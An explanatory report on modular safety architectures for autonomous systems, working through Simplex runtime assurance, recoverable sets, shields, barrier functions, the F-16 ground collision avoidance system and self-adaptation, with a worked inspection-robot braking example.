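# Modular safety architectures that separate monitoring, adaptation and ethical review in autonomous systems

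## What are the separate components, and why keep them apart?

A modular safety architecture separates the software that carries out an autonomous system's task from the software that checks it. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little human direction, such as a drone, a driverless car, a robot that inspects nuclear waste, or a software agent that spends a company's money. These systems increasingly rely on learned components, which work well most of the time but can't be fully verified. The modular approach keeps the learned component and adds other, usually simpler, components around it.

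Modular safety architectures draw on four fields that developed largely separately. Computer security supplied rules for who may do what inside a machine, control engineering supplied backup controllers, research on self-adaptive software supplied ways to reconfigure a running program, and machine ethics supplied components that check actions against norms. Their vocabularies don't match well, so defining some terms helps.

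### The mission controller and the four functions around it

The mission controller is the capable component at the centre, which pursues the task. It is usually learned and unverified, and four functions surround it.

The first component checks the system while it runs. A monitor compares the system's state, or an action that the mission controller proposes, with a stated condition. When the condition is about to fail, control passes to a safety controller, a simple, verified component that can do little except keep the system safe. Combining an unverified mission controller with a monitor and a safety controller is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex design.

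The adaptation manager changes the settings, parts or plans of the running system when conditions change. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sensor that should deliver 20 updates a second but drops to 10. The system can then disregard that sensor, rely on other sensors, change the mission or call an operator.

Limiting resources means enforcing budgets, or upper limits on the time, energy, computation, money or authority that a component may use. Components can exceed a shared budget together even when each behaves well on its own. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two software agents that share $100,000. Each may spend, but neither has access to what the other is doing, and if both spend at once they exceed the limit. A separate adjudicator that receives both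 proposals can prevent this.

The ethical reviewer is the component that judges proposed actions against moral, legal or professional norms. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built one for a care robot that coaches diabetic patients through exercises. It covers norms that a collision sensor does not. For example, if a patient falls short of the expected repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it must ask how they feel and what they would prefer.

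### One command, from sensor to motor

For example, an inspection robot might move at 1.5 m/s and reliably detect obstacles at 1.8 m with its laser scanner (LiDAR). Its brakes take effect 0.4 s after an obstacle comes within range, then slow the robot at 1 m/s². The robot travels 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 m before braking and another 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m while braking, so it stops in 1.725 m, with 7.5 cm to spare.

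The robot is in an aisle between waste drums. When a scan arrives, the mission controller works out where the robot is, plans a path and issues a command to go straight on at 1.5 m/s. This command is only a proposal. The central point of the design in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is that the agent proposes an action and a separate layer determines whether it may run now.

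A budget takes effect before the planner produces a command, because the planner has a fixed slice of processor time in which to compute it. If the planner hasn't finished when its slice ends, the other components still get their turn. An energy budget might also rule out a route that leaves too little charge for the trip back.

The ethical reviewer comes next. Suppose the route passes an open changing room and the robot's camera is on. The battery is full and nothing is in the way, but a rule against cameras in private spaces forbids the plan. This rule is an example from *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents. The reviewer can block the plan or, in some designs, approve it with a change, in this case turning the camera off.

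Then the monitor compares the free distance ahead with the 1.725 m the robot needs. If there is room, the command goes to the motors. If not, the safety controller substitutes a braking command.

The adaptation manager normally does not change this command, because it works over seconds or minutes and adjusts the system rather than individual actions. For example, if the LiDAR's update rate halves, the reaction delay grows, and the adaptation manager might lower the speed limit for all later commands.

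Designs differ in how they order the components. The three-layer proposal puts ethics and policy before any observation of the world. Qin and colleagues keep a monitor running after the action has started, since a person may walk into the workspace halfway through. A distance check has to come late and repeat often because its result is out of date within a fraction of a second, whereas a rule about cameras stays valid for longer.

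This arrangement fails if the mission controller has another route to the motors. Complete mediation rules that out by ensuring that no action can take effect without passing the check. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the classic formulation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well, and they distrusted any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the inspection robot, a maintenance mode that drives the wheels directly would break complete mediation, however good the monitor.

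### Three meanings of "separate"

Engineers call components separate in three different senses, and a design can have one without the others.

Separate code means that one program does the task and another, ideally written in a different way, checks it. Separate execution means that each component runs inside a partition, an enforced boundary that gives it memory, processor time or permissions that other components cannot take. Separate authority means that the mission controller cannot act alone and another component can block or override it.

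*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes the published system most similar to the inspection robot and shows how these components can be separated. The system is a small four-wheeled robot equipped to inspect a nuclear store. Its mission controller is a standard navigation package for ROS, the widely used Robot Operating System. A tiny safety program runs beside it with a single plan, which is to stop if an obstacle is too close. A third program, the interceptor, sits between the navigator and the motors. It normally forwards velocity commands unchanged, but replaces them with zero when the safety program calls for a stop.

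The code is separate, since the safety program runs in a Java framework outside ROS while the navigation software uses Python and C++. Authority is also separate, because the interceptor makes the final decision. However, both sides share one computer and one LiDAR, so a navigator that used too much processor time could delay the stop, and a blinded LiDAR would disable both the navigator and the safety program (a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components). Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge these risks and name separate processors and redundant sensors as the eventual aim.

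A safety component can be separate in some respects and not in others. A monitor on its own computer that can only write to a log has separate code and separate execution but no authority. Two copies of one language model, where the first proposes payments and only the second can release them, have separate authority but the same blind spots. A safety routine that the mission controller calls, and whose result it may ignore, has only separate code. "Independent" can refer to separate code, execution or authority, so it helps to find out which a designer means.

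### What separation buys and what it costs

The main argument for separation is that people can verify a small part when they cannot verify the whole. Fisher and colleagues make this argument for monitors, which are often easier to verify than the entire system because they are simpler. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that ordinary testing will miss flaws in a protection mechanism, because normal use rarely includes attempts to get around it. Someone therefore has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if it is small. The safety program in Safe-ROS consists of one rule and has been proved correct. Nobody has a comparable proof for the navigation software it oversees, which estimates position and plans paths by probabilistic methods.

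Separating components can also keep a fault in one from spreading to the others. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a diagnostic agent for a fleet of electric vehicles, in which a language model suggests explanations and remedies. The planner may produce an absurd plan, but the component that turns plans into tool calls rejects malformed or forbidden requests, and a supervisor enforces budgets and halts the episode if a check fails. The planner's mistake then wastes some time but does not affect a vehicle.

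The remaining benefit is that each rule is in one place, where people can read and change it. De Sanctis and colleagues can add or remove an ethical rule without rewriting the robot's mission software. In Qin and colleagues' design, the same agent can work under loose force limits in simulation and strict ones near people. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that most current AI agents combine what is effective and what is permissible in a single learned policy, so nobody can see which consideration prevailed or contest the weighing. They propose a moral module that determines which kinds of action are permissible, a decision module that picks the most effective action among those, and a guard that enforces the result. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had a more practical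 reason for separating ethical reasoning from the robot's control software. It let them check the ethical component with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program.

The most obvious drawback of separating components is that each one adds interfaces where coordination can fail. Nowaczyk observes that systems with a fast reactive layer and a slower planning layer usually fail through poor coordination, such as unclear authority or missing rules for handing over control, rather than through either layer alone.

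Delay is another drawback. In the robot example, the spare distance is 7.5 cm, which the robot covers in 0.05 s at 1.5 m/s. An extra check that adds 0.05 s to the reaction delay uses up the entire margin.

A monitor can also stop the robot unnecessarily. If it required 1.725 m of free space at every speed, it would stop an inspection robot each time the robot slowly approached a drum it was supposed to examine. In the Safe-ROS simulation, the safety program stopped the robot so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to change the navigator's settings, and the stops continued even then. They also warn that stopping does not make a robot safe if it comes to rest beside a hazard.

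### Guarantees and measured rates

Claims about these systems are either guarantees or measured rates. A guarantee is proved to hold whenever its operating assumptions about sensors, environment and hardware are met. A measured rate is how often something worked in a set of trials.

For the inspection robot, the guarantee would be that if the LiDAR detects every stationary obstacle at 1.8 m or more, the delay never exceeds 0.4 s and the brakes always deliver at least 1 m/s², the robot stops before it touches anything in its path. This holds however many awkward obstacles the robot meets. But if a damp floor reduces braking to 0.9 m/s², the robot needs 1.85 m to stop, and the guarantee no longer applies. The word "reliably" in the detection figure also deserves some suspicion, because the figure comes from sensor tests and the guarantee therefore depends on a measured rate.

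It also matters what a proof covers. Benjumea and colleagues proved that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it will eventually register that the robot has stopped. Their tool could not express deadlines, so "eventually" has no time limit. They also proved that a model of the interceptor outputs zero velocity whenever a stop is in force, but the model leaves out the ROS messaging that carries the commands. Neither proof includes a braking distance. Their stop threshold was 5 cm, which the robot in the example would cross in a thirtieth of a second. The robot stopped every time in physical tests, which is useful evidence, but unlike a proof, it gives only a rate measured over a modest number of runs.

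Qin and colleagues report both kinds of result for one system. They prove complete mediation, which means that no request reaches the robot without passing two checks. The proof is short and its conclusion is close to its premise, because the design gives the robot only one input channel and runs that channel through the checks. An audit of 240,000 logged decisions found no request that had bypassed the checks. Yet over 1,000 randomized simulated trials, the system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions and let through about one in 26. These results are consistent because complete mediation guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the check gives the right answer.

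The detection rate was 61.3% for violations that arose once an action was under way. The simulated detectors had preset sensitivities of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in four equally common environments, which average 60%, and the small surplus is consistent with the detectors getting more than one chance at a violation. The result confirms that the arithmetic works, but it is little evidence of how well a detector on a real robot would do.

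### Has anyone combined all four?

No published system appears to combine monitoring, adaptation, resource limits and ethical review with a proof for each, though some combine a few of these. Unpublished industrial or military systems could combine them all.

In 2018, Fisher and colleagues proposed a framework that came close to including all the components. It had runtime safety monitors, a model of the system's own parts to guide reconfiguration, and a deciding agent whose choices, including ethical ones, engineers could verify. It was meant for later development and had no component for enforcing budgets. Qin and colleagues have six components, covering admission, policy checks, monitoring, recovery, human override and logging, but none for ethical review. Their rules can cap force, speed and retries. De Sanctis and colleagues ran their ethical enforcer on a real robot with negligible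 added execution time, but they leave the system's adaptation logic to a separate implementation. The design of Jahn and colleagues has neither an adaptation manager nor a resource limiter, and apart from two proof-of-concept implementations, it has not yet been evaluated empirically. Nowaczyk covers budgets and checks thoroughly, but as design guidance rather than theorems. The three-layer proposal combines ethics, policy and operating conditions in one scheme, but it is a position paper and its assurances are probabilistic.

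Researchers in these fields describe the same gap. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) finds that existing work rarely connects ethical reasoning with core self-adaptation mechanisms, and *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) lists safety and ethical accountability during adaptation as part of a central open problem. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and finds formal verification and runtime monitoring poorly integrated in all four. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, recommends that practitioners start with a planner, a safety shell that intercepts unsafe actions, and a supervisor that handles adaptation. That pattern covers two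 of the four functions, and the report leaves formal verification of such combinations to future research.

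## How can a simple checker keep an unverified controller safe?

A monitor can keep an unverified controller safe by checking that, whatever the controller does next, a safety controller can still recover the system. The monitor does not need to evaluate whether the unverified controller's commands are good. Simplex works this way, and much of runtime assurance consists of variations on it.

### The Simplex architecture

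Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software without shutting down the plant. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The new software might contain errors, so a trusted controller could take over. Lui Sha, a co-author, generalized the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

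*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a slow, verified sorting program and a fast, unverified one. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The wrapper then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

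Steering commands are harder, because nobody can check in one pass whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command leads to. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system beyond what the safety controller can stabilize, and lets through all the others, including poor ones. One control cycle runs as follows:

1. The sensors deliver the current state to both controllers and to the monitor.
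2. The mission controller proposes a command, and the safety controller computes its own.
3. The monitor predicts every state that the proposed command could lead to by the next cycle, and checks that the safety controller could recover from each.
4. If it could, a switch sends the mission controller's command to the motors. Otherwise the switch sends the safety controller's command.

The monitor can return control to the mission controller once the system is well clear of danger.

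Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives optimized performance over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had by then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilize.

Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the mission controller do not corrupt the simple components, that these components run on time, and that they work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

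### The recoverable set

A state can be safe now even though harm can no longer be avoided. An inspection robot travelling at 1.5 m/s with a drum 10 cm ahead hasn't touched anything yet, but no brake will prevent the collision. The monitor therefore needs a stricter test than whether anything is wrong now.

The recoverable set, R, provides that test. It is a set of states with two properties:

- Every state in R is safe.
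- If the system is in R and the safety controller acts, the next state is also in R, for every disturbance that the operating assumptions allow.

The monitor passes the mission controller's command only if every state it could lead to is in R. Otherwise the safety controller acts.

To prove that this works, suppose the system starts in R. The monitor either passes the first command or blocks it. If it passes the command, the next state is in R, because that is what the monitor checked. If it blocks the command, the safety controller acts, and the next state is in R by the second property. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system never leaves R. Since every state in R is safe, the system is always safe.

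The argument uses no facts about how the mission controller works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a human or a random number generator. It does depend on the monitor's model of the machine, on accurate measurements and on the monitor finishing in time. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. For instance, if a robot's brakes wear out, the monitor keeps checking against a set that was correct before they wore out.

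Designers can rarely compute the largest possible R, so they use a smaller set that provably lies inside it. This is conservative, so the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. A more capable safety controller can recover from more states, which enlarges R and lets the mission controller operate in more of them.

### Deriving the robot's switching rule

The inspection robot's state consists of the free distance ahead, d, and its speed, v. The safety controller brakes at 1 m/s², and the total delay before the brakes take effect is 0.4 s. Suppose that 0.1 s of this delay is the longest possible wait for the next LiDAR scan, and the other 0.3 s comes from computation and the brakes.

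If the monitor orders a stop at the moment of a scan, the robot travels 0.3v before the brakes take effect and v²/2 while braking. The recoverable set therefore contains the states in which

d ≥ 0.3v + v²/2.

At 1.5 m/s this comes to 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575 m.

A monitor that waited until the distance fell below 1.575 m would act too late, since the robot would already have left the set. It has to consider where the robot will be at the next scan. Between scans the robot covers 0.1v, so the monitor can let it continue only if

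d − 0.1v ≥ 0.3v + v²/2, or d ≥ 0.4v + v²/2.

This is the stopping-distance formula, v·t + v²/(2a), which gives 1.725 m at 1.5 m/s. The 15 cm difference between 1.575 m and 1.725 m is the distance the robot travels during one scan.

R must also have the second property, that braking keeps the robot inside the set. Once the brakes take effect, the free distance and the remaining braking distance, v²/2, both shrink by v metres per second, so the margin between them stays constant until the robot stops.

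When a command changes the robot's speed, the monitor must check the stopping distance at the new speed. A robot moving at 1 m/s with 1.2 m free can continue at that speed, because it needs 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 m to stop. If the navigator commands 1.5 m/s, the robot would need 1.725 m, so the monitor must reject the command. The fastest acceptable speed is 1.2 m/s, which needs 0.48 + 0.72 = 1.2 m. At 0.2 m/s the robot needs only 0.1 m, so a rule that depends on speed lets it approach a drum that a fixed 1.725 m limit would keep it away from.

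Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, applied the same reasoning to a car that has to pull over and stop at a marked place. The remaining distance must always be at least v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is a comfortable braking rate. They modelled the car in Event-B, a method for building a design in layers and proving that each layer is consistent with the one above. They derived the switching condition while attempting the proof. Their monitor calculates two control cycles ahead, with the mission controller accelerating as hard as it can, because a switch decided in one cycle takes effect in the next.

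When the obstacle is a moving car, the required gap is smaller because the car in front also needs room to stop. Kobayashi and colleagues take the following car's stopping distance, v²/(2b), and subtract the front car's shortest stopping distance, using zero if the result is negative. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the following car brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² while the front car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 50 − 25 = 25 m before any allowance for delay. This assumes the front car never stops faster than its brakes allow, which is false if it hits a wall.

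### Shields, barrier functions and backup plans

In classic Simplex, the mission controller loses control of the machine after one bad command. For example, if the navigator commands 1.5 m/s with 1.2 m free, the robot brakes. Three variants intervene differently, and each requires something extra from the designer.

Shielding checks each proposed action and replaces only the unacceptable ones. In the example, a shield might refuse the faster speed and hold the robot at 1 m/s while the navigator stays in charge. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest combining the two approaches, so that a shield handles local violations and the safety controller takes over when an assumption fails or the system nears a safety boundary. Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as never entering an aisle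 until the door behind the robot has closed. The designer must know which actions are acceptable in every state and show that there is always at least one. Designers often work this out in advance on a simplified model with finitely many states, but the number of states grows very quickly as the model gains detail.

A control barrier function supports a gentler kind of intervention, in which a filter changes the proposed command as little as possible. The function, h, is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

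dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The system may approach the edge, but it must do so more and more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall at all. In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies this inequality.

For the robot, ignoring the delay, h = d − v²/2. If the command is an acceleration u, the condition becomes u ≤ γh/v − 1. With γ = 2 per second, a speed of 1.5 m/s and 3 m free, the robot may accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s², so the filter will rarely change anything. With 1.8 m free, the limit is −0.1 m/s², so the robot must start slowing gently. With 1.125 m free, the limit is −1 m/s², which is full braking.

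This approach needs an explicit model of how commands change the state and a function h for which the motors and brakes can always deliver an acceptable command. Finding such a function can be difficult for a complicated machine. A real filter must also allow for delay and the time between updates, which the inequality leaves out.

Black-box Simplex does not need a precomputed recoverable set. In each cycle, a backup planner produces a plan that starts where the proposed command would leave the robot and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as a standstill. The monitor checks the proposed command and the plan together. If they pass, the robot carries out the command and stores the plan. If they fail, it follows the plan it stored in the previous cycle, which the monitor has already checked. The robot therefore always has a checked backup plan, provided that it had one before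 it first moved.

The backup planner doesn't have to be verified, because a bad plan only delays the robot. The plan also isn't limited to braking in a straight line. It might turn the robot into an empty side aisle, which would justify a higher speed. However, the monitor must then predict whole trajectories in real time, and the safety argument depends on those predictions. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that computing every state a system might reach can take more memory and processing than a real-time system has, and that it scales badly to systems with many variables.

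### A pendulum and two rovers

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems around neural networks. The first balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and falls over unless the arm keeps correcting it. Its mission controller is a 769-parameter network trained in simulation, and its safety controller is a standard linear controller.

The state, x, consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, the states for which xᵀPx < 1, and used optimization to find the matrix P that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible. The value of xᵀPx serves as an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The safety controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives control back only when it falls below 0.1. Without that gap,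 the two controllers might alternate rapidly near the edge.

When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safety controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. Computing the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. A round trip through the network took up to 3.98 ms of a 4 ms control cycle, so the monitor also checks that the network's output has arrived on time.

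The pendulum does not quite have the guarantee described above, because the monitor checks the current state but does not predict the next one. A single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. The problem never arose in their experiments. They also tested points on the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The safety controller could recover from every point tested, though they note that sampling cannot prove it could recover from all points on the edge.

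Their second system is a rover that drives itself along a corridor, with a monitor that defines three zones around it. The outer two cap the speed at 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s. The innermost one stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The researchers set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. In one test they drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it enough to avoid a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms LiDAR cycle. They then doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The zones cut the rover's speed where necessary, and it still completed the course.

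These tests show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they are demonstrations in one laboratory's corridors and give no failure rate. The side zones were also a compromise, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and more cautious limits would have caused many unnecessary stops.

Safe-ROS, the nuclear inspection robot with the one-rule safety program, uses the same model of rover and puts more weight on proof. Benjumea and colleagues took its 5 cm stopping rule from an earlier hazard analysis. They wrote the rule in structured English, and a tool translated it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

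G(too_close → F stopped).

G means "always" and F means "eventually". A model checker then confirmed that every possible run of the safety program satisfies the formula.

The formula refers to what the program has recorded, which may differ from what the robot has done. The program's only plan issues the stop command and then records that the robot has stopped, so the formula would hold even if the motors kept running.

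A recoverable set would account for braking distance, which the Safe-ROS proofs leave out. The 5 cm threshold is the same at every speed, but with the example robot's delay and brakes it would be enough only up to about 0.11 m/s. In the physical tests, Benjumea and colleagues' robot stopped every time. They sent it to three inspection points among cones and barrels, some of which they moved from their mapped positions beforehand and others while it was driving.

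### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The most substantial field evidence comes from fighter aircraft, where the mission controller is usually a human. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities.

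The system combines GPS, a digital terrain map and data on the aircraft's performance. According to AFRL, it scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts a recovery at the last instant. The recovery is a simple maneuver in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.

The calculation has the same two parts as the robot's stopping distance. An aircraft diving at 30° and 250 m/s loses 125 m of height for every second before the pull-up begins, and then roughly another 215 m during a steady 5 g pull-up. If its height is less than the total loss, the manoeuvre can't prevent a crash.

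Pulling up early is safer but interferes with flying, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the pilot, and third to avoiding collisions. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. Pilots regard an automatic recovery before that point as a nuisance. The system has to begin its recovery between that point and the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance budget".

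Nuisance recoveries matter for safety as well as comfort, because pilots can switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The researchers also warn that pilots may trust it too much and fly more aggressively. Auto GCAS lacks complete mediation by design, because the pilot can override it.

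AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin's page still describes a 2020 installation as upcoming, so the total is probably higher now. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one survivor, a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high g-forces and later met the squadron that had tested the system. The system remains in use, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing its components in March of that year.

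A count of saves does not give a success rate, because it omits the crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design target of up to 98% of historical incidents, so it is better read as an estimate from past crashes than as a rate measured in service.

The Air Force does not appear to have published a rate of unwanted recoveries per flight hour, and two official accounts of its testing do not give one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one test programme included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Its final flight crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, partly to look for "nuisance fly-ups" at low level, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

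### What the ASTM practice asks for

Aviation has a written standard for this kind of design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out how to use runtime assurance when part of an aircraft can't meet the usual certification rules. ASTM, an international standards organization, lists this edition as active. The practice mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft, but it uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example and treats the pilot as the unassured component, because even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated.

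The architecture is Simplex with one addition, an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor and the safety controller use it. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360°, and compares measurements with each other and with known models of behaviour. The proof for the recoverable set assumes that the monitor knows the true state, and these checks are meant to make that assumption more reasonable.

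ASTM requires designers to identify the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and those in which at least one safety controller can deal with it. The system's coverage is the overlap. For the inspection robot, a glass door might lie outside the coverage because the LiDAR can't reliably detect it, even though the brakes would work. A wet floor might also lie outside it, because the LiDAR detects every obstacle but the brakes are too weak. The practice forbids use of the system outside its coverage.

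Several other requirements correspond to steps in the robot calculation. Designers must quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. They must set safe limits for the aircraft and an earlier threshold at which the safety controller takes over, so that the aircraft never crosses those limits. Exactly one component may command the output at any time, and switching between components must not cause harmful jolts. The monitor, switch and safety controller must also meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment.

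The practice is more lenient about false alarms. It recommends that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate, state that rate in the specification and prevent frequent switching back and forth, but it doesn't specify what rate is acceptable. It also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed mission controller. The proof would still hold, but the aircraft would spend much of its time in recovery.

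## How can a system change itself without losing what was verified?

A proof covers only the system that engineers analysed. When an adaptation manager swaps a sensor, raises a speed limit or loads new network weights, it changes that system, so the old proof may no longer apply. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a professional network for safety engineers, warns in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that adaptations can undermine the argument for a system's safety. It calls for systems to behave appropriately before, during and after a change, because a change takes time and can fail halfway.

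A system can also lose its guarantee when nobody changes its software. The inspection robot's guarantee depends on brakes that decelerate it at 1 m/s², and brakes wear out.

### The adaptation loop

The standard design for adaptation comes from data centres. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, argued at IBM that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to run by hand. They divided each part of a system into a managed element, which does the ordinary work, and an autonomic manager, which watches and changes it. The autonomic manager is an adaptation manager, and it works in a loop:

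1. Monitor: collect measurements from the managed element and its surroundings.
2. Analyse: work out whether something needs to change.
3. Plan: choose a change and the steps that lead to it.
4. Execute: carry out the steps.

All four steps share knowledge, such as a model of the system and its goals, which is the K in the loop's name, MAPE-K. The "monitor" step only gathers information, unlike the monitor in runtime assurance.

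Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that upgrades itself by installing five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system returns to its old version while another component looks for the cause. Reverting is enough when someone can correct a faulty invoice, but it can't undo a robot's collision. RoboSAPIENS, a European project on self-adaptive robots, therefore uses a step called "Legitimate" to verify a planned change before the robot executes it, as *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* describes.

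According to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), industry widely applies the principles behind this kind of adaptation. But the adaptation loop is slow for a robot, and *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) notes that conventional versions don't suit control loops that run 20 to 50 times a second. The adaptation manager can adjust a control loop's settings but can't take part in every cycle.

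### Worn brakes

Suppose the inspection robot's brakes wear until they deliver only 0.75 m/s². At 1.5 m/s the robot still travels 0.6 m before the brakes take effect, but it now needs 1.5² / (2 × 0.75) = 1.5 m to brake. It stops in 2.1 m, and its LiDAR reliably detects obstacles only at 1.8 m, so the old speed is unsafe. The adaptation manager has to find the speed at which the robot stops in exactly 1.8 m:

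0.4v + v²/1.5 = 1.8.

Multiplying by 1.5 gives v² + 0.6v − 2.7 = 0, and the positive solution is about 1.37 m/s.

Lowering the speed limit is not enough, because the monitor also uses the braking figure. If the monitor kept using 1 m/s², it would let the robot continue at 1.37 m/s with as little as 0.4 × 1.37 + 1.37²/2 = 1.49 m free. The robot actually needs 1.8 m, so it would hit the obstacle at nearly 0.7 m/s. The adaptation therefore has to change the monitor, which the guarantee depends on most, as well as the navigator.

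The guarantee also lapses during the change. When the adaptation manager detects the wear, the robot may already be travelling at 1.5 m/s with an obstacle 1.8 m ahead. That state is outside the recoverable set for worn brakes, and no new setting can return the robot to that set in time. Slowing to 1.37 m/s takes about 0.6 s, including the delay, but the wear could go undetected for much longer than that.

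Designers have three main ways to keep a guarantee through such changes. They can restrict the system to configurations verified in advance, verify each new configuration while the system runs, or fix a safety envelope and let the system change freely within it.

### Configurations verified in advance

Engineers could prepare a short list of speed limits for the robot, based on the deceleration its brakes can deliver: 1.5 m/s for at least 1 m/s², 1.37 m/s for at least 0.75 m/s², and 1.15 m/s for at least 0.5 m/s². If the brakes are weaker than that, the robot stays where it is. Each entry sets the navigator's speed limit and the monitor's braking figure together, and the engineers prove every entry before the robot leaves the workshop. The adaptation manager then only has to pick the entry that matches the brakes.

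*Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), from the German research organization Fraunhofer, describes a similar approach for cars. A sensor that measures how fast the car is turning may lose its calibration when the temperature drops. The car can replace its reading with an estimate, but the estimate is less accurate, so the components that use it must change their settings too. Engineers can write contracts stating what each configuration assumes and guarantees, and the car adopts only combinations whose contracts are compatible. People still carry out the whole risk analysis during development.

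The work of verifying every configuration grows quickly with the number of options. Ten components with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) reduces this work for an underwater vehicle by analysing a family of configurations in one model, in which some transitions are possible only when a particular feature is active. The modelled vehicle is simplified and has few features.

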